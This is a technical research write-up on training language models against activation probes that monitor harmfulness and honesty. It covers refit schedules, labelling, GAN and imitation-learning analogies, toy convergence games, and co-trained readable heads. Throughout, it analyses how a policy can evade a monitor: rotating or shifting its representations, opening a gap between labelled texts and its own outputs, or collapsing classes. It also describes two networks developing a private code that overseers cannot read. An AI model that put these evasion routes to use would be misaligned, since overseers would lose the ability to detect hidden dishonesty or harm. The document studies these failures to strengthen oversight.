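When gradients pass through the probe, a rough calculation gives an upper limit on the time between refits. Each small step lowers the score of a given text by about ηλ|∇s|², as derived earlier. If harmful texts start out a distance m above the threshold on average, the probe stops flagging a typical one after about

m / (ηλ|∇s|²)

updates. With a margin of 1 and a fall of 0.2 per update, that is five updates, similar to what happened in the Llama run. An interval of 100 updates would have left the probe useless for most of that run.

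Detached probes seem to last longer. In Fel and colleagues' number puzzle, they lost about a tenth of their balanced accuracy over 150 updates. Dingeto saw probes fail within 1,500 steps of ordinary continued training and concluded that monitoring a model still in training requires explicit recalibration. The size of a step varies too much between studies to base a schedule on these numbers. A developer can instead score a few hundred labelled texts with the old probe every few updates and refit when its accuracy drops. This check takes much less compute than a full refit because most of the compute goes into running the texts through the model, and the check uses fewer texts.

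Refitting too often can also do harm. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the trade-off for a different quantity, which is how much training questions depend on visual tools. It re-estimates this at intervals while using reinforcement learning to train a model that calls those tools. Intervals of 25 steps or fewer added 14 to 36% more computation and made training less stable, because the running estimate followed noise. At 400 steps, the estimate was so out of date that it helped little more than one that was never updated. Intervals from 50 to 200 steps worked about equally well.

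Those numbers don't apply to probes, but the problem with noise may. If each refit uses a small new sample of labelled outputs, the probe's direction will vary randomly between refits, and the model will adapt to that variation. Reusing the same texts avoids most of this noise, which may be one reason refitting after every update worked in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

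A scorer that reads only text can go longer between updates than a probe, because changes in the policy's internal representations don't affect it unless they change what the policy writes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) fine-tunes a reward model on new grades at a fixed interval, such as every few hundred steps, and found that results didn't depend much on the exact interval. This suggests that a developer could update a probe on two schedules, rerunning the old labelled texts through the current policy often to keep up with its activations, and collecting new labels less often to keep up with its writing.

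The whole probe may not need refitting each time. Wehner and Fritz passed gradients through frozen probes during training and refitted the probes only afterwards. The AUROC of a single probe had fallen slightly, to 0.942, compared with 0.974 in ordinary fine-tuning, and new probes reached 0.973. They think the scores had mostly moved down together, so lowering the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. That was one run on a 1-billion-parameter model, and the penalty hardly changed its behaviour. Under stronger pressure, the model could still evade the probe by representing the property along another direction, which a new threshold can't correct.

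### Last weights or a fresh start

In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, continuing from the last probe weights took 2,000 steps instead of 5,000 for a single probe, and 500 instead of 3,000 for a group of 16.

If the fit runs long enough, a single linear probe should reach about the same loss whether it starts from its last weights or from fresh ones. The hinge loss is convex in w and b, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the fit stops early, a probe that started from its last weights will still point partly in the old direction. Groups of probes and probes with an extra layer aren't guaranteed to reach the same loss from different starts, and each fresh start can lead to a different solution.

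The behavioural results don't favour either method. Refitting from scratch gave a lower harmfulness score than updating for one combination of model and probe type, and a higher score for the other three. With only 40 test requests, the smaller differences mean little. When the probe was refitted from scratch, abliteration undid more of the training, and harmfulness became harder to read at some later layers. These isolated observations hint at a disadvantage, possibly because a new direction every time pushes the model in more varied ways, which would spread the damage. The researchers concluded that refitting the probe at all matters most.

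### How many probes, and at which layers

Evidence is mixed on whether using more probes helps, though it should make evasion harder because the model has to satisfy all of them at once. On Mistral, the trade-off between harmfulness and general performance was almost the same with anywhere from 1 to 64 non-linear probes, and a single linear probe did about as well. On Llama, training with 16 updated probes left the model much less harmful than training with one, although both setups had separated harmful from benign activations about equally well before training. How well a probe detects harm at the start is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal.

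Wehner and Fritz found little benefit from using more than one frozen probe. Toxicity was 0.35 with a penalty from either one probe or ten, and 0.38 without a penalty. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ten probes, using them in turn gave an average toxicity of 0.35, while averaging their scores and picking one at random both gave 0.39. Each toxicity rate comes from only 100 prompts and one seed, so these differences may be noise. Ten probes seemed to help in preference learning with DPO, where the probe only ranks completions and no gradient passes through it. Held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.994 after training with ten probes, compared with 0.938 after training with one.

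If one updated probe works about as well as several, refitting may already provide much of the variety that a group of probes would. Over 50 updates, the model faces 50 versions of the probe, one at a time. A group has the advantage that the model must satisfy all of its probes at once.

There is less evidence about which layers to probe. The harmfulness probe read only layer 19, while the honesty runs combined penalties from 16 layers, 20 to 35. Because the property and the number of layers changed together, the results don't show which arrangement is better. In principle, later layers can still recover the property from the information that remains after a single-layer probe, since the probe's gradient reaches only the layers before it. Probing many layers limits this recovery, but it also adds penalties that the model can satisfy by damaging its text and leaves fewer untouched layers for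 independent checks.

### Old texts or new outputs

The labels for a refit can come from texts collected before training or from the policy's current outputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses texts collected before training throughout. Its 1,500 labels stay valid because a harmful text remains harmful however the model represents it, so a refit needs no new labeling, only another pass of the same texts through the model.

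Old texts can't teach the probe to recognise new kinds of harm that the policy finds during training. Honesty labels can also go out of date, because a text that was a lie for the original model could become a sincere error after training.

Labelling current outputs addresses both problems but costs more. It requires a judge that doesn't depend on the probe, and the options depend on the property:

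- A stronger model can grade samples from the latest checkpoint, as in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. This works for properties visible in the text, at the price of a call to the larger model for each label.
- A program can label outputs when the right answer is known. *Cooper* (2025), which trains a reward model alongside the policy, uses a rule to find a correct response among the policy's outputs and has an assistant model write an incorrect one. The labels are cheap, but a probe fitted this way might learn to recognise the assistant's style instead of the error.
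- The task itself can supply the label. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, predict whether a robot will fail from the commands it issues, and label each episode by whether the robot succeeded.

None of these works well for hidden dishonesty, which developers would most like probes to detect. If a grader could reliably recognise such lies from the text, developers would need the probe only to save money. A developer can instead tell the model to lie on some prompts, which gives labels without a grader, but instructed lies may differ from those the policy tells to earn reward. Liars' Bench probes perform weakly on MASK, which suggests that the two kinds of lie often do differ.

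Successful training further increases the amount of labeling needed, because harmful outputs become rare. If 40% of outputs are harmful, a developer has to label about 1,900 to find 750 harmful ones, but if 1% are, the developer has to label 75,000. Using the current probe to choose which outputs to label would reduce this number, but it would leave out harmful outputs that the probe misses, so at least some of the sample has to be random.

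Two results make the shortage less serious. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tested probes for spam and honesty with a few positive examples and up to thousands of negative ones. When positives were very scarce, adding many negatives worked better on average than keeping the two classes equal, so a developer can keep all the harmless outputs found while searching for harmful ones. Huang and colleagues keep old examples so that their failure detector doesn't run out of failures to learn from. At every step of reinforcement learning, they retrain it from scratch on recent episodes and 200 fixed episodes from the original policy.

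Combining old and new labels also worked best in the closest controlled comparison, which used reward models that read text. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, they collected preferences on the policy's latest outputs for 1,000 instructions, using a larger reward model in place of human judges, and trained a new reward model from the same starting weights. Pooling the labels from all rounds produced better policies than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample from every round. Training the reward model took more compute each round, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

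For a probe on the policy, pooling requires saving the texts instead of their activations, so that the current model can process them all again at each refit. The extra processing takes modest resources compared with obtaining the labels.

Better labels didn't always correct a policy that had already learned to exploit the scorer. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover in the third or fourth, even with newly trained scorers. Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it discarded what the policy had learned. If probes behave the same way, a developer who discovers late that a probe is out of date may have to return to an earlier checkpoint as well as refit the probe.

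## The contest between probe and policy

When a developer refits a probe after every model update, the probe and the policy train alternately. Each refit helps the probe separate harmful activations from benign ones, and the next model update lowers the scores the probe gives the policy's completions. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images and other data, alternate in the same way, and researchers have worked out when such training converges and when it cycles. The comparison is limited because a GAN's classifier learns to distinguish real samples from generated ones, while a probe learns a property that someone else has labelled.

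### The GAN objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), the estimated probability that x is real data and did not come from the generator. The objective is

min over G, max over D of V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

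where the first average runs over real data and the second over random noise. Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it.

Suppose the generator stays fixed, and let p_data(x) and p_g(x) be the probabilities of x in the real data and in the generator's output. The sample x then contributes p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x)) to V, which is largest when

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

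If an image is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator, D*, gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. The generator does best against D* by reproducing the real data exactly. D* is then ½ for every sample, and V equals log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39. Any mismatch raises V by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero only when they are identical.

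Finding the best discriminator before every generator update would take too much computation. Goodfellow and colleagues instead take k discriminator steps for each generator step, with k = 1 in their experiments, and rely on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its optimum. Their convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update and that training adjusts the generator's distribution p_g directly. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for global convergence no longer hold when training adjusts network weights instead, as it does in practice.

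### From generator and discriminator to policy and probe

| | GAN | Training against a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Learner under pressure | Generator | Policy |
| Classifier | Discriminator | Probe |
| Classifier's input | A sample | The policy's activations for a text |
| Label | Real or generated | Harmful or benign, from an outside source |
| Examples for fitting the classifier | Real data and the latest generated samples | Often texts labelled before training |
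| Classifier at chance | Success | Ambiguous |

A GAN's generator learns from a gradient that passes through the discriminator, so the discriminator's closest match is a probe through which the policy's loss is backpropagated, rather than a detached one.

The choice of loss affects how strong a gradient the policy receives. Early in GAN training, the discriminator can reject generated samples with near certainty, and log(1 − D) then gives the generator almost no gradient. If D is 0.01, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score is 1% of its maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest maximising log D for the generator instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. The hinge penalty from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, max(0, 1 + z), avoids the problem because its slope is 1 for every score above −1, including the scores of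 texts that the probe flags with great confidence.

A GAN also constrains its generator more than a probe constrains a policy. If the generator keeps producing the same few images, the discriminator can learn to reject them, so the generator has to match the variety of the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the generator can collapse to a few outputs if it trains too long without a discriminator update. A harmfulness probe doesn't penalize repetition as long as the repeated text is harmless. The Mistral model that kept repeating one sentence therefore scored well on its probe, and only a KL penalty or another term in the reward could rule out that behavior.

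### Whether the two sides are opposed

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), on GANs, defines a zero-sum game as one in which the players' losses always add up to zero. In the zero-sum version of the GAN game, any change that lowers the generator's loss raises the discriminator's by the same amount.

A probe and a policy can both do well at the same time. The probe's loss is its error on labelled texts, and the policy's loss is the score of its own completions. If the policy starts writing harmless answers, its loss falls, and the probe's error on the labelled texts need not change. A GAN's generator cannot lower its loss without raising the discriminator's, because the discriminator is trained to label every generated sample as fake, however good it is.

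*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) helps explain where the conflict in a GAN comes from. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the policy (the actor) learns from a second model (the critic), which predicts how much reward an action will bring. Their objectives are normally compatible. The paper describes a GAN as an actor-critic method in an odd environment, which randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one, regardless of what the actor draws. The environment gives a reward of 1 when the image is real.

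The critic learns only that certain features correlate with reward. When the actor adds those features to its images, the reward doesn't rise, so the critic assigns them less value. Pfau and Vinyals conclude that the game becomes adversarial because the actor has no causal effect on the true reward.

Their argument suggests distinguishing two ways a policy can change a probe's score, although they don't discuss probes. A policy can change whether its next answer is harmful, so it affects the true label through what it writes. But a given harmful text stays harmful however the model represents it. If an update lowers that text's score, the new score is wrong, and the next refit will tend to correct it. The same update can contain both kinds of change, so training against a probe is adversarial where it changes how the policy represents text, but potentially cooperative where it changes what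 the policy writes.

### What chance accuracy means

A GAN's designers want the discriminator's accuracy to fall to chance, because then generated samples look like real ones. But when the accuracy of an overseer's probe falls to chance, the bad behaviour may have stopped, or the probe may no longer be able to detect it.

The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on which texts it is measured on. If none of the policy's latest outputs is harmful, the probe has nothing to detect in them and its AUROC is undefined. A fixed set of labelled texts contains harmful examples whatever the policy now writes, so a fresh probe that scores at chance on them can no longer detect the property. A probe trained alongside the policy can also score at chance because it lags behind the policy's changing representations, which is one reason to fit a fresh one.

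### The simplest unstable game

A simple game with two numbers shows why a contest like this may never settle. One player chooses θ to minimize the product θφ, and the other chooses φ to maximize it. The equilibrium is at θ = φ = 0, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, study a GAN in which all the real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator scores a sample x as φx. θ roughly corresponds to the distance between harmful and benign activations along one direction, and φ to the probe's weight on that direction.

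If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the updates are

θ_new = θ − ηφ

φ_new = φ + ηθ

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms:

θ_new² + φ_new² = (1 + η²)(θ² + φ²)

With step size η, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, wherever the players start. If η = 0.1, it grows by 1% a step, so after 100 steps the distance is √(1.01¹⁰⁰), or about 1.64, times its starting value. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

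Mescheder and colleagues describe how this happens. While θ is positive, φ keeps rising and pushes θ down. φ is largest when θ reaches 0, so θ continues past 0 and becomes negative. φ then has to fall below 0 before it can push θ back up.

It helps if the players take turns, with the second responding to the first's new value. The quantity θ² − ηθφ + φ² then stays exactly constant, so the pair moves around an ellipse. With η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and one lap takes about 63 steps. Mescheder and colleagues show that alternating steps never converge in this game, although they don't spiral outward unless the steps are very large.

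### A pull that damps the cycle

Suppose the first player also feels a pull of strength γ towards zero:

θ_new = θ − η(φ + γθ)

With simultaneous steps, the squared distance is now multiplied by an average of 1 − ηγ + η² per step while the pair is still circling. This factor is below 1 when γ is greater than η, so the pair spirals inward for γ between η and 2. Above 2, the pair stops circling, and if the steps are small it still converges until γ gets close to 2/η.

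The table follows the game for 100 steps from θ = 1 and φ = 0, with η = 0.1.

| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no pull | 1.64 |
| Alternating, no pull | 1.02 |
| Simultaneous, γ = 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Simultaneous, γ = 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Simultaneous, γ = 1 | 0.01 |

Mescheder and colleagues apply the pull to the discriminator instead, by penalising the squared gradient of its score with respect to its input. In this game, stability is the same whichever player the pull acts on. They prove that GANs with this penalty converge under certain assumptions if they start close enough to an equilibrium, and they used it to train image generators that collapsed without it. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score is the weight vector w, so the same penalty is ordinary weight decay.

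The KL penalty resembles a pull on the policy, but it pulls towards the reference model, which is usually not where the contest would otherwise end. If the reference lies at r in the toy game, θ still goes to 0, while φ settles at γr, just large enough to hold θ there against the penalty. This happens only because φ can grow without limit. If φ can't exceed 1, and r = 2 and γ = 1, then θ stops at 1, halfway between the reference and the point where the two classes would coincide.

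The second difference is more serious for probes. The KL penalty does not change when the activations rotate in ways that leave the output unchanged, so a probe and a policy could in principle cycle indefinitely. The turning probe directions in the September 2026 experiments could be a sign of this, although some of the turning may be noise from refitting.

Whether endless cycling is bad for oversight depends on what θ measures. If θ is the distance between harmful and benign activations, a fresh probe can tell them apart whenever θ isn't zero, which is almost always the case in an undamped cycle, but it can't once the game converges. If θ is how harmful the policy's writing is, the developer wants convergence. The same equation fits both cases, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer one training method over another.

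### Letting the probe move faster

Another way to stabilise the contest is to let one side learn faster. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives the discriminator and the generator separate learning rates and shrinks the generator's rate faster over time. Eventually the generator changes so little between discriminator steps that the discriminator can reach its best response. If the generator changes too fast, it keeps forcing the discriminator to adapt to new outputs before the generator can use what the discriminator has learned.

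There is a proof that training the two sides on different time scales converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither side can lower its own loss by a small change. With equal time scales, the available theory only guarantees that training keeps returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution. The proof doesn't require the two losses to be opposites, so it can cover a probe and a policy with different aims.

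It does have conditions that training against probes may not meet:

- For a fixed generator, the discriminator has to settle at a local best response.
- That best response has to change smoothly as the generator changes.
- The generator in turn has to settle when it faces this best response.
- The gradients have to be smooth, which excludes networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero.

The toy game fails the first condition. Unless θ is zero, the second player can always do better by making φ larger, so it has no best response. Mescheder and colleagues found that using two time scales didn't help in this game. Extra steps for the second player don't help either. At η = 0.1, the game keeps cycling when the second player takes up to 400 steps for each step of the first, and spirals outward when it takes more.

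A linear probe with a hinge loss is better behaved than the toy game, because some finite set of weights minimises its error on the labelled texts. The September 2026 study takes 2,000 probe steps per model update. That many steps would lead to divergence in the toy game, but they bring a hinge-loss probe close to its minimum loss before the policy changes again. Several probes may fit equally well, in which case the solution could jump from one to another as the policy changes. Weight decay on the probe prevents this by making one solution the best, and Heusel and colleagues also suggest it as a way to meet the conditions of their proof.

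The ratio depends on the size of each policy update as well as the number of probe steps. A policy update with a large learning rate can move the activations so far that even a perfectly fitted probe is out of date one step later. Heusel and colleagues make the related point that learning rates don't translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other. For a probe, the drop in accuracy between refits would measure this disturbance directly.

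### What a refit cancels

This argument comes from the algebra of linear probes, not from experiments. As shown earlier, after any invertible affine map of the activations, some linear probe reproduces the old scores. If a model update shifts, rotates or stretches the activations of all texts alike, refitting the probe on the old labelled texts can therefore cancel the change, and the policy gains nothing from it.

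Suppose the activations of the labelled texts shift by a vector c, but those of the policy's own completions shift by c + d. The refit uses only the labelled texts, so it cancels c but not d, and the scores of the policy's completions change by w·d. This change comes from the mismatch between the texts used to train the probe and the texts it has to score.

In a one-dimensional example, the probe's hinge penalty is max(0, 1 + z), where z is the distance above the threshold. For simplicity, the refit places the threshold midway between the two labelled classes.

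| Change | Labelled harmful | Labelled benign | Policy's completions | z after refit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; completions are harmful | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Everything shifts by −3 | −1 | −5 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the policy's completions shift by −3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The policy writes benign text | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| All activations move to one point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

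The policy gets exactly as much reward for opening a gap as for writing benign text. It gets less for merging the two classes, but it can get stuck there. Once the classes coincide, the best probe has a weight of zero and gives every text the same score, so the policy has no gradient toward a higher reward.

All three outcomes are equilibria, meaning neither the probe nor the policy can gain by changing alone. A proof that training converges therefore does not show that it converges to good behaviour. Where it converges depends on which outcome is easiest to reach from the starting model, much as Neel Nanda argues about probes in general.

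The policy's completions are usually more probable under its weights than text from other sources, and they may also differ from the labelled texts in length, format or subject. A gap might open if the network learned to process harmful content differently based on one of these features. But the same weights process both sets of texts, so when the gradient passes through the probe, much of the change it causes in the representations of the completions should also occur in those of the labelled texts. Refitting the probe cancels this shared change, and only the rest can build up over many updates.

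A GAN is less prone to this kind of gap because its discriminator trains on the generator's latest samples at every step. A developer can get similar coverage by adding samples of the policy's current outputs to the probe's training data at each refit, but unlike a GAN's samples, these don't come with labels.

### When a classifier reached chance too soon

The closest precedent for refitting a probe on a changing network comes from research on fairness. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to remove information about a tweet writer's race, gender or age from a network's representations. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier used the vector for one of two unrelated tasks, either predicting whether the tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji or predicting whether it mentioned another user.

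A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the demographic attribute from the same vector. The encoder was trained to make the adversary fail, using a gradient-reversal layer that flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. The classes were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

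On the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy for race fell to 49.0%, which seemed to mean that the information was gone. The new classifier reached 56.0% on the same data, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. Similar gaps appeared in every combination they tried:

| Main task and attribute | New classifier, encoder trained normally | New classifier, encoder trained against the adversary |
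|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the accuracy above chance for race on the emoji task, but only about a sixth for gender, even though the adversary did little better than guessing in both cases.

Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers also recovered the attribute from the encoder's training tweets, so the encoder had not merely learned to hide it in those examples. The tweets from which race could still be predicted contained rarer words, and Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words got too few updates for the adversary to remove their traces. If so, refitting a probe on a modest set of texts may do little about rare kinds of harmful content.

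Another possible explanation is that the adversary always lagged slightly behind the encoder, which changed throughout training, whereas the new classifier could learn from a fixed encoder. But restarting the adversary from new weights every few epochs didn't help, and neither did training it for a while before its gradient reached the encoder. Using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy for race to 54.8%, but with ten the main task could no longer be trained. Larger adversaries and stronger penalties helped in some settings and hurt in others.

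The result shows that a network can still contain information that a classifier trained alongside it can no longer detect, so a developer shouldn't use that classifier to test whether the information is gone. The information was also hard to remove even when removal was the explicit goal, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to fit a working probe later.

The analogy is imperfect because the encoder couldn't change who had written a tweet. In Pfau and Vinyals's terms, its actions had no effect on the true label, so it could satisfy the adversary only by evading it. A policy trained against a harmfulness probe can also write something harmless. The encoder was also a one-layer recurrent network, far smaller than a modern language model.

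### A discriminator as the reward

In robotics and control, researchers have used a constantly updated classifier as a reward for years. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained policies for simulated physical tasks from recordings of an expert, without any reward from the environment. Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy learns to make the two look alike. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the core of the objective as

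min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where s is a situation and a is the action taken in it. Here D is high for the policy's behaviour, and log D serves as a cost. At equilibrium D is 0.5 everywhere, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, and the policy is indistinguishable from the expert.

GAIL resembles a detached probe more than an ordinary GAN does. Its policy is trained by reinforcement learning on a cost the discriminator assigns, and no gradient passes from the discriminator into the actions. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL outperformed competing methods by a wide margin, so a scorer that is updated during training can provide a workable reward without passing a gradient to the policy. But the discriminator takes states and actions as input, not the policy's internal activations, so the policy can't improve its score by representing the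 same behaviour differently.

The policy updates use TRPO, which limits the KL divergence between each new policy and the one before it. According to Ho and Ermon, this keeps noisy gradient estimates from making training diverge. The policy can still move far over many updates, whereas a KL penalty towards a fixed reference restrains the total distance. The limit on each update matters more for a probe that has to keep up with the policy.

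Ho and Ermon also discuss what happens when the scorer is too simple. Earlier imitation methods used costs that were linear in a set of features. When the weights have a total length of at most 1, the largest difference in average cost that any such scorer can find is

max over w of w·(f_π − f_expert) = |f_π − f_expert|

where f_π and f_expert are the average features of the policy and the expert. A policy can therefore satisfy every linear scorer by matching the averages. If the expert's feature is always 0, a policy that produces 2 half the time and −2 the other half passes, although none of its actions resembles the expert's.

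The same applies to activations. If a developer trained linear scorers to distinguish the policy's completions from benign reference texts, and compared the average scores of the two groups, the policy could evade detection by matching the reference texts' average activation. Labels for individual harmful texts make the test stricter, but a linear probe still can't detect differences that appear only in how several directions combine.

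Discriminators also differ from probes in how well they can reuse old data. Actor-critic methods often stabilise training with a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the critic continues to learn from. When Pfau and Vinyals tried this with a GAN, they couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions. This is probably because the discriminator has to compare real data with the generator's current output, which old samples misrepresent. By contrast, a harmful text from an earlier checkpoint is still harmful, which may be why pooling old and new labels worked for Wolf and colleagues' reward models.

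### A reward model that learns with the policy

*Cooper* applies the idea of joint training to a language model that solves mathematics problems. The policy takes a GRPO step using scores from a reward model, and the reward model then takes a step of its own. It learns from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, with the loss

−log σ(R(correct) − R(incorrect))

where R is the reward model's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the correct answer pulls ahead. The reward model also sees a reference answer to each question.

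The labels come from a rule-based checker. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct (345 of 360), but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers because it often failed to parse unusual formats. *Cooper* therefore uses the checker only to choose positive examples and to confirm that deliberately altered answers are wrong. The reward model scores everything else, including correct answers that the checker would have rejected.

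This arrangement is less adversarial than a GAN because the policy is rewarded for correct answers and the reward model is trained to score them highly. The checker ties the reward model's training to a standard independent of both models. *Cooper* also resets the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy at the start of each iteration, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each iteration, much as TRPO limits each update.

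The paper reports that joint training beat both a fixed reward model and the rule-based checker and reduced reward hacking. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, average accuracy rose by 0.54%, which is a small gain for a method that trains a second model throughout. The gain over the fixed reward model is probably a better measure of the effect of updating than the gain over the checker, since even a fixed reward model can accept answers in formats the checker can't parse.

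## Training the model to stay readable

In the training loops described so far, the probe and the policy have different losses, and the policy can lower its loss by evading the probe. A developer can instead train the model and the probe on the same loss, so that the model learns its task while keeping a chosen property easy to read from its activations. This removes the pressure to hide the property, but it doesn't make the model behave better.

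### One loss for the model and the probe

The shared objective is

min over θ and φ of L_task(θ) + α · L_head(h(θ), y; φ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L_task is its usual training loss. The second term comes from heads, small classifiers with weights φ that are attached to one of the model's layers. Each head takes an activation h and predicts a target y from outside the model, such as a human label. L_head measures the error of these predictions, and α sets how much that error counts.

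A linear head computes the same kind of score as a linear probe, and Steven Byrnes acknowledges in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that there is no sharp line between the two. The important difference is how the model can lower the loss. The table compares the penalty from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, max(0, 1 + z), with a head's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·z), where z is the score and y is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer.

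| What the model writes | Score z | Penalty on the score | Loss of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie that the classifier detects | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A lie that the classifier misses | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| An honest answer | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the lie removes the penalty but adds 2 to the head's loss. The penalty pushes the activations of everything the policy writes towards lower scores, whereas the head's loss separates lies from honest answers by pushing the scores of lies up and those of honest answers down. The model and the head also follow the gradient of a single function, which small enough steps always lower, so they can't cycle endlessly as in the previous section's toy game.

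The main weakness, shown in the first row, is that the head's loss doesn't penalize lies that the head detects, so it doesn't discourage lying. A developer could add the penalty as well, but unless the policy's own completions also have labels, the policy could avoid the penalty by exploiting the gap between labelled texts and completions described in the previous section.

The shared loss also allows the direction in which the model represents the property to change. If the residual stream rotates and the heads rotate with it, the loss stays the same. Some linear probe can therefore still read the property, but a probe fitted earlier and not retrained can become inaccurate.

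### RECAP

Dingeto tested this objective under the name RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), first on small transformers trained from scratch. The training stories filled five blanks in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The heads read the activation at a point after the first three had appeared. Fresh probes could then read, with 100% accuracy, everything the heads had learned to predict, in all five runs across this and a second scenario. The heads couldn't predict the activity or the ending, which the model hadn't yet read, so they didn't appear to be inventing information.

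The second test continued pretraining Pythia-160M on 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The targets came from the text, so they needed no human labels. One set of heads predicted whether each word on a list had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and another identified the word eight positions back. The table gives results for the word lists. "Balanced" means the loss gives extra weight to the rare cases in which a word is present.

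| Words on the list | Loss and weight α | AUROC of fresh probes | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | None | 0.77–0.80 | None |
| 8 | Unbalanced, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 64 | Unbalanced, 1.0 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.064 |
| 64 | Balanced, 0.1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| 512 | Balanced, 1.0 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

Training the model to stay readable can increase its language-modelling loss. An increase of 0.01 nats lowers the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token by about 1%, and an increase of 0.14 to 0.20 nats lowers it by 13 to 18%. With 64 words, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.034 nats over three seeds. The loss rose much more in the run with 512 words, but that run also used ten times the weight, which could also be a reason for the larger increase. Pythia-160M's activations have only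 768 coordinates, which may not leave much room for 512 separate words.

In the small transformers, the cost was only 0.001 nats.

### Readability needs upkeep

The heads have to stay in place. After Dingeto removed them, the listed words became less readable, like the word eight positions back described earlier. Fresh probes' AUROC for the listed words fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps and to 0.79–0.81, close to the control, after 2,000. The new training text came from a different source, but this was not the cause, since readability fell just as far in another run on unseen text from the original source.

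Applying the head loss every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. AUROC stayed at 0.85 to 0.90, and a fresh probe could still identify the word eight positions back 89% of the time. Each of these results comes from one run, and Dingeto didn't measure how much the intermittent version raised language-modelling loss.

Restoring readability later would probably take longer than maintaining it. In the original training at the lower weight, the heads that identified words were still near chance after 400 steps. A developer who wanted a property to stay readable through reinforcement learning would therefore need to keep applying the head loss during that stage too, at least intermittently.

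### A code only two networks understand

Networks trained on a shared loss can settle on a private convention that raises their joint score but means nothing to anyone else, a failure that doesn't arise between networks trained against each other. Dingeto found this in natural-language autoencoders, in which one network, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both networks for accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true.

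In one example, the story was about Mia, who was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and went on to paint. The reconstruction scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured how much the score fell. Changing the true name lowered it by only 0.01, but changing the mirror lowered it by 0.11 and the painting by 0.14. The reconstructor was relying on false words, including one about an activity the model hadn't yet read when it computed the activation.

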